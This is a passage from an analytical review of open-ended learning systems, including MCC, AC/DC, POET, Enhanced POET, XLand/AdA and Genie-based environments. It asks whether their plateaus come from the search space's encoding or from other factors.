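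MCC is therefore weak support for the claim that open-endedness needs an unbounded search space. Brant and Stanley based their case for MCC on the interaction between two populations, each with its own constraint. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute its continuing novelty to the opportunities that new mazes and new solvers create for each other. Expanding mazes came later, as a more demanding setting for the existing algorithm. Brant and Stanley's 2020 follow-up limited resources to keep the population diverse, which removed the need to measure the distance between genotypes.

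What the encoding can express still matters, perhaps more than usual, because the criterion gives so little direction. *Minimal criterion artist collective* (2022) applies MCC to images and music without training data, and notes that this puts the emphasis on the design of the creative medium.

### Complexity by drift

Wang and colleagues make two criticisms of MCC, neither about the encoding. One is that MCC doesn't reward mastery. A solver that blunders through a maze meets the criterion just as one that takes the shortest route does, so solvers have no pressure to improve. The solved maze becomes a possible stepping stone to another maze.

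Their other criticism is that complexity in MCC can arise only through drift, random change that selection does not favour. They imagine a challenge slightly harder than one the population can already solve, which no current agent can solve but one could learn to in a reasonable time. MCC deletes it at once, as happened to maze D in the invented round. Their own system, POET, would probably have kept such a challenge and trained a walker on it.

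Drift can still make mazes more complex, even when complex mazes have no advantage over simple ones. Suppose that the first maze has no walls, and that each new maze has either one wall more or one wall fewer than its parent, with equal probability. A maze can't have fewer than zero walls, so the population can spread only towards more walls. In this simple model, the typical number of walls after n generations is about the square root of n, which is 10 walls after 100 generations and 100 walls after 10,000.

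The number of walls rises more and more slowly, however, since reaching ten times as many takes a hundred times as many generations. If the encoding allowed only 50 walls, the population would eventually fill the range and the rise would stop. Removing the cap would let the rise continue. In this model, a larger space postpones the plateau, as the weak form of the claim predicts, but doesn't speed up the search.

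Real mazes also have to be solvable by at least one solver. A harder maze survives only if some solver can already solve it without having been selected for that ability, as solver 4 could with maze C. How quickly mazes can become harder therefore depends on how well solvers handle mazes they have never seen. Even if the maze encoding were unbounded, the algorithm would still delete maze D.

### From mazes to language models

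*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that can answer questions and write code. The paper's system, AC/DC, from the company Sakana AI, maintains an archive of LLMs and an archive of tasks, and each archive changes in response to the other.

A task consists of a question, an answer and a Python function that automatically scores a model's response, and can run the response if it is code. Text and code can be of any length, so this encoding sets no limit on a task's size or complexity. The models' encoding is much more restricted. Every run starts with at least three LLMs made by further training the same base model, and all their descendants have the same number of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

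The program creates new models by merging and mutation. To merge two parents, it subtracts the base model's weights from each parent's, which leaves the changes that training made. It then combines the two sets of changes in some proportion to form the child. To mutate a model, it breaks each table of weights into patterns, each with its own strength, and adds a little noise to the strengths of the first few.

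This can ruin a model, so AC/DC has a gibberish filter as a minimal criterion. A judge LLM checks whether a new model's answers to three random tasks are coherent, and the program discards the model if they are not. The filter is more lenient than the solvers' criterion in MCC, because a model can pass it without solving anything.

In the next stage, the program ranks the remaining models using their results on the tasks. It records each model's results as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every task solved. The best model always stays. Every other model's score is its average distance from the nearest models that perform better.

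Suppose there are five tasks, and the program compares each model only with its nearest better rival. Model X solves the first four tasks, Y the first three, and Z the last two. X has no better rival, so it stays. Y differs from X on one task, so it scores 1. Z differs from X on four tasks and from Y on all five, so it scores 4. Z ranks above Y, although it solves fewer tasks, because it solves the fifth task, which X and Y both fail. This ranking partly answers the complaint about mastery, since a model now benefits from solving more tasks, especially ones that its rivals fail.

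The tasks don't depend on drift either. At regular intervals, a larger "scientist" LLM receives an existing task, three others for reference, and an instruction to write a harder, easier or novel version. Which instruction it gets depends on how many of the current models solved the original. The new task then goes through several checks:

1. The program finds the three most similar tasks in the full archive, and a judge LLM decides whether the new one is different enough.
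2. The scientist LLM tries to solve its own task, and the program runs the scoring function. If there are errors, the scientist revises the task.
3. The impossible-task filter removes any task that no model in the population could solve, and puts its parent back in its place.

The impossible-task filter applies MCC's criterion for mazes to tasks, and it has the same weakness. It rejects tasks that are slightly too hard along with those that are impossible or badly written. The instruction to write harder tasks may produce more of these near misses, which Wang and colleagues wanted to keep, but the filter discards them.

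### What the evolved models could do

At the end of a run, the program selects a team of three or eight models that together solve as many of the evolved tasks as possible. Dai and colleagues then tested the teams on established benchmarks that the evolutionary process had not used, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Their main measure, *Coverage*, is the share of questions that at least one model in the team answers correctly.

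The table shows the average difference in Coverage, in per cent, between AC/DC's teams and three alternatives. In the control, a single general-purpose model from the same family answered each question as many times as the team had members, with some randomness in its answers. The larger model and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, each answered once.

| Base model | Team of 3 against control | Team of 8 against control | Team of 8 against larger model | Team of 8 against GPT-4o |
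|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −0.45 | −1.04 | +8.83 | +2.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.40 | +0.61 | +9.78 | +6.95 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.49 | +1.54 | +9.48 | +10.71 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.35 | +7.04 | +12.69 | −7.72 |
| Average | +2.45 | +2.04 | +10.19 | +2.99 |

The gains over the larger model and GPT-4o are measured by comparing eight answers with one, and extra answers can only raise Coverage because wrong ones carry no penalty. The control is the fairer comparison, and most of the average gain over it comes from DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the teams of eight were only about 0.4% ahead on average, and the teams of three about 0.1%. Teams of three also beat three hand-picked specialist models by 3.99% on average, though not for Qwen3.

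A user usually needs one answer, and Coverage assumes that somebody can tell which of the eight is right. Dai and colleagues also tested methods of choosing a single answer, and report that these succeeded more often with AC/DC's teams than with the baselines. But the teams did not always keep their advantage over larger models. With Qwen2, the team of eight was 8.83% ahead of the larger model in Coverage, but 2.19% behind it when the team had to give a single answer.

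Coverage also improved as evolution continued, and one evolved model did better than the best of its starting models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These results suggest the process was still finding useful models during the runs. They provide little evidence about the effect of the open task format, because the comparisons are with other models and not with a version of AC/DC that has a more limited format.

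The open task format might not be enough to keep AC/DC going by itself. Models with a fixed number of weights, stored at a fixed precision, can do only finitely many different things. If the population could no longer produce a model that could solve a harder task, the impossible-task filter would remove every harder task the scientist LLM wrote. The closed encoding of the models would then limit the tasks too, however much the task format could express.

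## POET and Enhanced POET: a fixed encoding against an expressive one

POET comes closer to a direct comparison of encodings than AC/DC or Chromaria does. Dai and colleagues did not test AC/DC with a more limited task format, and all twenty Chromaria runs used the same encoding. POET's 2019 and 2020 versions trained the same kind of walker on courses from two very different encodings.

### A run, step by step

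POET maintains a population of courses, each paired with one walker, and repeats three operations. The intervals below are those of the 2020 experiments.

1. **New courses.** Every 150 rounds, the program looks for courses whose walkers score at least 200. It picks parents among them at random, changes some or all of their numbers, and gives each offspring a new seed and a copy of the parent's walker. It discards candidates that are too hard or too easy and ranks the rest by novelty. Starting with the most novel, it tries the current walkers on each candidate, pairs it with the best of them, and checks the difficulty again before admitting it. When the population is full, the oldest courses move to an archive.
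2. **Training.** In every round, each walker gets one step of training on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, creates 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network, scores them all, and shifts the original towards the alterations that scored well.
3. **Transfer.** Every 25 rounds, the program tries each walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. A walker that does better than the present one takes its place.

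In 2019, three runs with transfers produced and solved extremely challenging courses, while three runs without transfers solved none. Wang and colleagues call a course extremely challenging if its stumps reach a height of 2.4, its gaps a width of 6, and its roughness a value of 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard test course on which they based the domain. All six runs used the same encoding, so something else made the runs without transfers stall well inside their search space.

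### Counting the courses

The original encoding describes a course by five features, three of them ranges.

| Feature | Value when it first appears | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 at either end | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 at either end | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 at either end | 5 |
| Number of steps in a staircase | 1 | 1 | 9 |
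| Roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

Step height has 351 possible ranges, as do stumps and gaps. With nine possible staircase lengths, that makes 351 × 351 × 351 × 9, or about 3.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> combinations, not counting roughness and the seed. A run of 60,000 rounds makes at most about 205,000 candidates. Even if each had a different combination, they would cover only about one combination in 1,900.

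The comparison with Enhanced POET needs a smaller count, because Wang and colleagues describe the original encoding there as having only stumps, gaps and roughness. The stump and gap ranges can be combined in 123,201 ways. Roughness can take any value up to 10, but if we count only differences of 0.6, the largest change a single mutation can make, it has 17 levels, and the total is about 2.1 million combinations. By round 20,000, when the original POET levelled off, it had generated at most about 68,000 candidates, equal to 3% of that total. The share of combinations it tried must be lower, because offspring differ from their parents by only a step or so and many candidates repeat each other.

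So the original POET stopped with courses still untried. Its novelty measure can't have ruled them out as too familiar, because it only ranks candidates and never rejects one. If the encoding was responsible, the walkers must have had nothing new to learn from the untried courses or found them too hard.

### Landscapes drawn by a network

Enhanced POET replaces the list of obstacles with a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small neural network that turns positions into a pattern. Given a horizontal position *x*, the network returns the height of the ground at that point. Evaluating the network along the whole course produces a landscape.

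Each node of a CPPN applies a simple function to its input. Wang and colleagues allow mutations to use five functions, including the sine, the square and the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. In a simplified case, the first network multiplies *x* by a constant, so the ground is a straight slope. A mutation then inserts a sine node, and the slope becomes a row of even hills. If a later mutation squares *x* before it reaches the sine node, the hills get narrower further along the course. Each addition changes the whole landscape but builds on the existing pattern.

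The program evolves these networks with NEAT, the method that Brant and Stanley used for their maze solvers. The first networks usually have no nodes between input and output, so the first courses are flat or sloping, and later ones are more detailed. *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (2022) also combines CPPNs and NEAT, but generates three-dimensional terrain.

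Enhanced POET's networks can grow without limit, so in theory they can describe any landscape with one height at each position. This makes the encoding *universal*, meaning that it can express everything in a stated class. The class excludes overhangs, tunnels and ceilings, which need more than one height at the same position. It also excludes moving platforms, because time is not an input to the networks.

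The program must also turn the network's output into terrain. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023), which borrowed its terrain generator from Enhanced POET, reads the CPPN at 200 evenly spaced points, so a course consists of 200 heights however large the network grows. If the walker could tell apart only 100 different heights, there would still be 10<sup>400</sup> courses, so the limit has no practical effect on the supply. But it shows that an encoding with no limit on network size can still produce only a finite number of distinct courses.

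### Novelty without a list of features

The old novelty measure did not work with the new encoding, because it compared parameters such as stump height and gap width, which a CPPN does not have. Comparing the networks themselves would be unreliable, since two very different networks can produce nearly the same terrain, and a small change in one weight can alter the whole course.

Wang and colleagues therefore compare courses by how they rank the walkers. The program runs every current and archived walker on a course and clips the scores to fixed lower and upper bounds, because hopeless failures and easy successes are equally uninformative. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.

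Suppose three walkers, A, B and C, score 290, 260 and 210 on flat ground, which gives them ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course with stumps they score 60, 120 and 250, because C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on the flat but helps it over obstacles. Their ranks there are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the distance between the two courses is √2, or about 1.41. On a gentle slope they score 280, 240 and 190. These scores give the same ranks as on flat ground, so the distance between those two courses is zero, even though they look different.

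The measure depends on the walkers, because two courses that demand different skills look identical until some walker does better on one than on the other. A population of very similar walkers could therefore make a varied set of landscapes look uniform.

Enhanced POET also changed the rule for transfers. In the original version, a newcomer replaced the current walker if it did better immediately or after one step of training. Scores vary by chance, so many replacements were not real improvements. The new rule requires the newcomer to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both immediately and after a training step. This reduced the chance of replacement from about 50% to 22%. It also saves computation, because only newcomers that pass the first test are trained.

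### Counting what a run invents

The last of the four changes is a measure of progress, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS). A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the walkers the run had produced so far, and if some walker later solves it. The first condition excludes courses that an earlier walker could already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

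ANNECS is a better measure than a count of distinct courses, which would keep rising as long as the program drew new seeds. A flat ANNECS curve means that new candidates are already easy for some walker, too hard for all of them, or never solved. ANNECS therefore depends on both the courses and the walkers, and the curve could flatten because the encoding can't produce more suitable courses or because training no longer produces better walkers.

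ANNECS also gives every course it counts equal weight. A course with a new kind of obstacle adds one to the count, and so does a course only a little rougher than the last. In Taylor's scheme, this means ANNECS doesn't distinguish exploratory novelty from the more radical kinds.

### Where the curves part

Wang and colleagues plotted the median ANNECS over five runs, each with 60,000 rounds and a population of 40 courses. POET and Enhanced POET performed similarly until POET began to level off. Enhanced POET slowed only slightly after 30,000 rounds.

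"Enhanced POET" attributes the original POET's plateau to its encoding. The encoding could support only a finite number of obstacle types with regular shapes and limited variation, so the supply of new environments gradually ran out. The paper's explanation for the enhanced version's slowdown is that later courses were harder, so walkers needed more training to reach the score at which a course may reproduce, and new courses came less often. The data behind this explanation are unpublished, but the 2019 POET results make it plausible. In those results, courses in the lowest class of difficulty took an average of 638 rounds to solve, and extremely challenging ones took 2,178.

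A separate experiment tested whether the later courses were harder. From each of five enhanced runs, Wang and colleagues took one course from the first tenth, one from the middle and one from the last tenth, choosing the course with the lowest initial score each time. They tried to solve these 15 courses without POET, using the same amount of computation. In one approach, they trained new walkers directly on the course. In the other, they started on flat ground and raised the landscape to its full height in steps of 2%. They tried each approach with evolution strategies and with PPO, another widely used training method.

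These approaches could solve early courses, but they did significantly worse than POET on those from the middle and end of the runs. The rising count therefore included some difficult courses late in the run. The experimenters had picked the hardest-looking ones, so the result doesn't measure how difficult the average late course was.

When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, most were specialists, and walkers from later courses often failed earlier ones. This suits the ranking measure, which depends on walkers having different strengths, but a higher count did not come with more capable individual walkers.

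### Was it the encoding?

In the plateau comparison, the two systems differed in encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule. In a plain-language account of the work, the researchers credit all three changes for the longer run of innovation. They say the new encoding made more variety possible, and the other two changes made it practical to explore.

The appendices of the 2020 paper contain two narrower experiments, but both use the original encoding, so neither tests the effect of changing it. The first changed only the novelty measure, and POET needed about 82% more computation to reach the same variety and levels of difficulty as before. The second changed only the transfer rule, and POET reached the same levels with about 80% of the computation.

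| | Original encoding | CPPN encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original novelty measure and transfer rule | Levels off after about 20,000 rounds | Impossible without a substitute novelty measure |
| New novelty measure only | Same difficulty, 82% more computation | Not tested |
| New transfer rule only | Same difficulty, 20% less computation | Impossible without a substitute novelty measure |
| Both | Not tested | Still rising after 60,000 rounds |

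The appendix results give some support to the paper's explanation. If the new measure or the new rule had opened up much more of the old space, we would expect harder or more varied courses, but neither produced them. The measure also slowed the search. However, these experiments compared the difficulty levels POET reached, not how ANNECS changed over 60,000 rounds. The two changes might also have a benefit together that neither has alone.

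The most useful missing experiment would run both algorithmic changes with the original encoding for 60,000 rounds and measure ANNECS. If ANNECS levelled off at about round 20,000, the encoding would be the likely cause. If it kept rising, the algorithmic changes would account for most of the improvement. The experiment requires no new method, since the researchers had already run each change with the original encoding.

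Even that would not show which property of the encoding mattered. The old encoding had both maximum sizes and a short list of shapes, and the CPPN removed both restrictions. The maximum sizes may not have mattered. In the charts of solved courses that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, the scales end at 8 for gap width and 3 for stump height, though the encoding allowed 10 and 5. If the charts cover the range that walkers managed, the encoding still allowed wider gaps and higher stumps, but they were too hard. In that case, raising the maximum sizes would have achieved nothing, and the gain came from new shapes. One could test this by doubling the maximum sizes in one set of runs and adding a few obstacle types in another.

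The comparison also provides very little evidence about unboundedness. In Enhanced POET, NEAT's settings limit each mutation to one structural change, and the program doesn't combine networks from two parents. It creates new courses about 400 times in a run, so a line of descent has at most about 400 mutations. A network that starts without intermediate nodes can therefore gain no more than about 400 of them, and almost certainly far fewer, since mutation removes nodes nearly as often as it adds them. Capping the networks at 400 intermediate nodes would not have changed the runs.

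With that cap, and with weights stored at ordinary computer precision, the search space would have been finite, so the absence of an upper limit does not explain why the enhanced version kept going for 60,000 rounds. Comparing a small set of shapes with a vastly larger one can support only the weak form of the claim. One could test for an effect of the limit itself by capping the CPPNs at two, five, ten and twenty nodes, then checking whether each increase delays the plateau and whether the delays get shorter with each successive increase.

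More recent work has the same problem separating causes. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes agents that evolve under constraints instead of a score to maximise. After an earlier version reached a ceiling in complexity, the project replaced its fixed genetic alphabet with a CPPN and, at the same time, introduced speciation, which groups similar agents so that new designs don't have to compete with established ones immediately. In preliminary tests with four random seeds, genome complexity and the number of species differed between the real and sham conditions. Either change could have helped the agents past the ceiling, or both may have been necessary.

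### The same landscapes with different walkers

In both versions of POET, the walker's network had a fixed shape, with two layers of 40 nodes between the sensors and the motors. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, kept the CPPN landscapes and changed the walkers. They ran Enhanced POET with the original network, with two layers of 20 nodes, and with networks that NEAT could enlarge during the run. To save computation, they halved the population to 20 courses.

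With the smallest networks, ANNECS stayed far lower, and the run never reached 80 solved courses. With two layers of 40 units, ANNECS rose as fast as with growing networks at first but slowed after about 13,000 rounds. In the best version with growing networks, it kept rising at a steady rate. Nasir and colleagues conclude that a walker of fixed size eventually lacks the capacity for more complex courses, and that a bigger fixed network would only delay this.

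The landscape encoding was the same throughout, so the differences must have come from the walkers and the way they learned. This is direct evidence that even with an expressive encoding, something else can determine how fast the system progresses. However, the experiment used only two random seeds per version, because a single run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours.

The capacity explanation is less convincing than the result. For most of the run, the best version had the smallest networks of those compared, so a shortage of nodes can hardly have slowed the larger fixed ones. The versions also differed in other ways. Enhanced POET trained one network per course with evolution strategies, while NEAT evolved a population of networks for each course. The best version also tested many more individuals, and its total running time was about three times as long.

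The transfer rule also made a large difference. In the best version, a transfer replaced only one species (a group of similar networks) in the population. Replacing the whole population worked less well, which Nasir and colleagues attributed to the loss of useful skills. With random transfers or none, the growing networks performed so poorly that the researchers stopped those runs early. An open-ended encoding for the walkers was of little use without a good way to share what they had learned. The original POET had also needed transfers to solve its hardest courses.

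The best version did produce more versatile walkers. Nasir and colleagues took the 20 latest courses from each of four versions and tested each version's walkers on the 60 courses from the other three. The best version's walkers left only 10% of those courses unsolved.

The walker's fixed body is a further limit, and in 2019 Wang and colleagues suggested evolving it too. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) did this within POET. But a new encoding for bodies can add a new limit. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* encodes each creature's body and controller in 288 bits. That allows at most about 5 × 10<sup>86</sup> creatures, all built from a small set of rectangles and circles that move in regular waves. No search could try them all, but however varied the ground became, none could produce a creature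 that moved in a different way.

### A universal encoding in a small world

Wang and colleagues expected even Enhanced POET to run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, writing that the idea of obstacle courses would "succumb to its own finitude".

A larger set of landscapes can't prevent this. The CPPN can generate any number of walls too high to climb and bumps far smaller than the walker's foot, but the walker can learn only from obstacles of intermediate size.

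Longer courses don't solve the problem, because each attempt ends after 2,000 time steps. A course too long to cross in that time counts as unsolved even if it is flat. Within that length, and at the level of detail that affects the walker, only a limited number of obstacle sequences call for different behaviour. The number may be enormous, which is why the limit is hard to see in a run of 60,000 rounds.

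The CPPN controls only the height of the ground. It cannot change gravity, friction, the walker's body and sensors, the time limit or the reward. The walker is always rewarded for moving to the right efficiently and without falling. No landscape can make it useful for the walker to carry an object, remember where it has been or cooperate with another walker. In 2019, Wang and colleagues proposed encoding the reward along with the rest of the environment, so that the program could vary the goal as well as the ground. Later systems went further by writing environments as code.

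After the 2020 experiments, Wang and colleagues attributed the remaining limit to the domain and described the algorithm as "arguably unbounded". That claim is hard to assess until the algorithm runs in a richer domain, where the minimal criterion, the ranking of walkers or the training method might turn out to have a limit of its own. The results of Nasir and colleagues suggest that the training method may reach its limit first.

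They hope next for a domain without bounds, "or at least with bounds beyond our conception". The second option is a large concession, because a domain whose limits no one can imagine may still be finite.

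## XLand and AdA: a very large but fixed space of tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. XLand varies the goal as well as the terrain, as Wang and colleagues had suggested for POET. It contains far more tasks than any agent could try, but its designers chose all the ingredients in advance, so an agent could still run out of new kinds of task, as it could with POET's courses.

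### Worlds, goals and rules

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the behaviour of any other players. The world is a walled grid of ready-made tiles at different heights, some of them ramps, with movable objects on top. The game gives each player a goal, which is a condition on the state of the world, and the player earns a reward at every moment the condition holds. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

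Stooke and colleagues build larger goals by joining relations such as "see", "hold" and "near" with "and", "or" and "not". This notation can express any logical condition on a given list of relations, so it is universal in the same sense as Enhanced POET's networks. But the number of different goals is finite. A goal is defined by which combinations of the list's roughly 200 entries earn a reward, so formulas beyond a certain length only restate goals that shorter ones already express. The formal definition of XLand allows any number of players, which would make the space unbounded, but the experiments had at most three.

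The space is still enormous. Stooke and colleagues calculate that a 9-by-9 grid of tiles has more than 10<sup>16</sup> usable layouts, and that goals made of three alternatives with three relations each give more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a second version of XLand. They limited each goal to a single relation or its negation, and added *production rules*, which change how the world works. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. Other rules are dead ends that destroy objects the player needs. The program can hide all or part of a rule, which forces the player to experiment.

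AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. In one test task, AdA must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects needed to make it. With one or two trials, AdA tries combinations and either makes the cube or destroys the objects it needs. With eight, it scores almost as well as a version given extra training on the test tasks.

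| Part of a task | What varies | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| World | Size, layout, positions of objects | The tiles, four shapes, three colours, the physics |
| Goal | Which relation must hold, and between what | The list of relations |
| Production rules (2023 only) | What triggers a rule and what it produces | The form of a rule |
| Other players | Their goals and skill | Their bodies and controls |

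The 25 billion tasks usually mentioned in connection with AdA are a sample, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Bauer and colleagues estimate that the goals and rules could generate at least 10<sup>40</sup> tasks, and for convenience they drew the sample from these before training. Hughes and colleagues mistakenly describe 25 billion as the number of possible tasks.

### Tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

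Most randomly chosen tasks teach an agent nothing, because it either fails completely or succeeds easily. Both teams therefore made the program choose tasks according to how the agent was doing. In 2021, the program ran each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a control that acted at random. It used the task for training only if it passed three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
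2. The agent usually does better than the control.
3. The control does badly.

Rewards in XLand ran from 0 to 900. Suppose a high score means more than 450, and the control averages 1 on some task. If the agent scores between 20 and 200, the task passes. If it scores 600 every time, the task is too easy, and if it scores 0, too hard. This resembles POET's minimal criterion, except that the thresholds change during training. Several agents train at once, and when one clearly outperforms another, the program copies the better agent's thresholds to the other with small changes.

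AdA's main runs used a different method, *prioritised level replay*. It keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks, ranked by how badly the agent predicts its own rewards in the last trial. An agent that always fails or always succeeds at a task can learn to predict its rewards, so a large error suggests that the agent has only partly learned the task. A newly drawn task replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if the agent's error on the new task is larger.

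The choice of training tasks mattered a great deal in both projects. When Stooke and colleagues removed task selection, the score that their agent exceeded on 90% of tasks fell by about 65%. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA did much better with selected tasks than with random draws from the same pool. Selection also made the tasks harder over time, with more rules to discover, although neither selection method aimed at complexity. The space was the same with and without selection, so a plateau under random draws would have been little evidence of what the space contained.

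### More tasks and larger agents

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks in unfamiliar worlds. To find out whether the number of training tasks mattered, they trained agents on either the full pool of 25 billion tasks or a pool of 200 million, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. For each pool, they trained agents of two sizes, with 23 million and 75 million parameters in the Transformer, which serves as the agent's memory. Both sizes scored higher with the larger pool, and the larger agent gained more.

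The smaller pool can't have run out of tasks, even in AdA's longest run, which had 100 billion steps. A trial takes at least 75 steps, and the program runs a training task for 30 trials before choosing again, so that run could train on at most 44 million different tasks. That is less than a quarter of the smaller pool and under 0.2% of the larger one. But an agent trained on the smaller pool would have met each of its 4,000 worlds many times. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large agents are especially likely to overfit to a small pool, which means learning its peculiarities instead of general skills. The larger pool probably helped by supplying more varied parts.

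Another experiment changed the variety of the worlds while keeping the number of tasks roughly equal. One group of agents trained in 4,000 different layouts, and the other in a single empty room with 5,000 different starting arrangements. Both had the same 50,000 games. In the varied worlds, larger agents did better up to at least 75 million Transformer parameters, but in the empty room, performance began to fall after 42 million. This suggests that making agents larger can stop helping when the worlds are too simple, however many tasks there are. However, the evidence for the fall comes from only one larger size, 57 million. The two groups also learned at first from different teacher agents, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the worlds.

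"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" also compared agents of seven sizes, with 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters (41 million to 533 million parameters in total). All were trained for 75 billion steps on the pool of 25 billion tasks. Larger networks scored higher, especially on the tasks where agents did worst and when agents had more trials. Plotted on logarithmic scales, scores rose with size in a roughly straight line, with no sign of levelling off at the largest network.

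### What levelled off after a month

Hughes and colleagues write that AdA's novelty starts to plateau after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits on both the richness of the task space and the size of the network. They call AdA "finitely" open-ended, with a horizon of about a month. They add that with ten times as much computation, it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended.

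The published evidence for this plateau is limited. A month is also roughly how long the main single-agent run lasted, with about a week to train a teacher and four weeks to train AdA on 64 of Google's specialised chips. At the end, AdA "had not reached convergence", which Bauer and colleagues took as a point in favour of open-ended learning. They also reported that progress had slowed for networks of every size in the scaling experiment. But they were measuring scores on test tasks, and an agent can raise its score without doing anything new, or learn a new skill that barely affects the score. Four of the eight people who wrote the 2024 paper had also worked on AdA, so their judgement deserves some weight, but the plateau is still an extrapolation from the slowdown in these scores.

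If we accept the plateau, it is hard to attribute it to the search space alone. Adding tasks helped, but so did using a larger network with the same tasks. The results also suggest that the training itself contributed, a possibility Hughes and colleagues don't mention. Bauer and colleagues trained a network with 23 million Transformer parameters, then started again with an identical one that imitated the first for a while before learning by itself. The second network did much better, even when they counted the first one's training as part of its own. They suspect that networks develop poor representations early on and have trouble unlearning them. In 2021, Stooke and colleagues had similarly found that a fifth generation of agents, which began by imitating the fourth, overtook it even when the fourth kept training for just as long. In both cases, the earlier agent had stalled below the performance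 possible with the same tasks and a network of the same size.

Bauer and colleagues also found tasks that XLand could express but that hardly ever came up in training. In one hand-made test, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. People could solve it but AdA could not, and such situations are extremely rare in the training pool. The researchers built the test in XLand, so the encoding allows it. Drawing billions more tasks in the same way would leave such situations just as rare, but a generator that looked for them might help without enlarging the space.

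### Worlds from a learned simulator

Since AdA, researchers have tried to replace hand-made worlds with learned ones. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see next from what it has seen and done so far, so nobody has to list the tiles or write the physics. Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such models could generate far larger and more realistic sets of tasks.

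The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's Genie models. Google DeepMind (2024) used Genie 2 to create unfamiliar test environments for its game-playing agent SIMA, each from a single image. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced the following August, can also change a world while it is running, such as by altering the weather or adding a character. The company advertises "infinitely diverse worlds" on the model's web page, *Create your own worlds*.

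Genie 3 replaces only the world part of an XLand task. Google, quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, said that the model "is not aware of the agent's goal", so goals and rewards have to come from somewhere else. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) got them from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another scores the attempts, and the agent, itself based on Gemini, learns from the scored attempts. The team reports that SIMA 2 learned new skills this way, including in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3.

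Having Gemini propose and judge tasks removes XLand's fixed list of relations, since a task can be anything Gemini can put into words. In practice, tasks are limited to those Gemini proposes and can judge correctly. XLand could check exactly whether a sphere was near a cube, but a learned judge can make mistakes and may reward an agent for things it hasn't done.

Generated worlds have a similar limitation. Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford, gave Genie 3 a photograph. The model continued the scene beyond the edge of the picture, and nothing showed which parts came from the photograph and which it might have made up from its training data. A simulator of this kind can combine familiar things in an immense number of ways, but it has to extrapolate how unfamiliar combinations behave. In a demonstration described in Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of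 its simulated worlds*, a herd of deer added to a ski slope did not move very realistically. XLand's production rules are far stranger, but the program applies them exactly every time. That consistency may matter more than realism for an agent that has to discover how a world works by experiment.

Genie 3 also caps the length of an interaction, which TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) lists among the model's weaknesses. The cap rules out long tasks, as POET's step limit did.

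Other recent systems adapt the tasks they generate to the agent. In *GenEnv* (2025), a language model that invents tasks trains alongside the agent that attempts them. The tasks became more complex while the agent's success rate stayed within a set band, but *GenEnv* measured complexity by the length of the task description, which can grow without producing a new kind of task. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a language model with fixed weights to build scenes suited to the agent's current ability, and agents trained this way did better than agents trained in fixed environments. Like the results from AdA's curriculum, this is evidence that choosing tasks well improves training. Neither result shows that a learned generator delays a plateau longer than XLand's grammar would. Testing that would require a long training run of the same agent with each.

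The SIMA Team expects better world models and better agents to keep improving each other. This could loosen the limits of the training data if the simulator learns from new experience. But experience gathered only inside the simulator can't correct its errors about the outside world. Correcting those errors requires new recordings, or agents acting in environments the simulator didn't generate.

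## Environments written as computer programs

XLand's designers listed the ingredients of its tasks in advance, and a learned simulator such as Genie 3 depends on its training data. Program code avoids both constraints because it can set out rules that nobody listed or recorded. A computer will also apply those rules the same way every time. Languages such as Python are *Turing complete*, meaning that programs written in them can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Code is therefore the obvious candidate for anyone who thinks an open-ended system needs an encoding without limits.

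### PowerPlay: a search through all computable tasks

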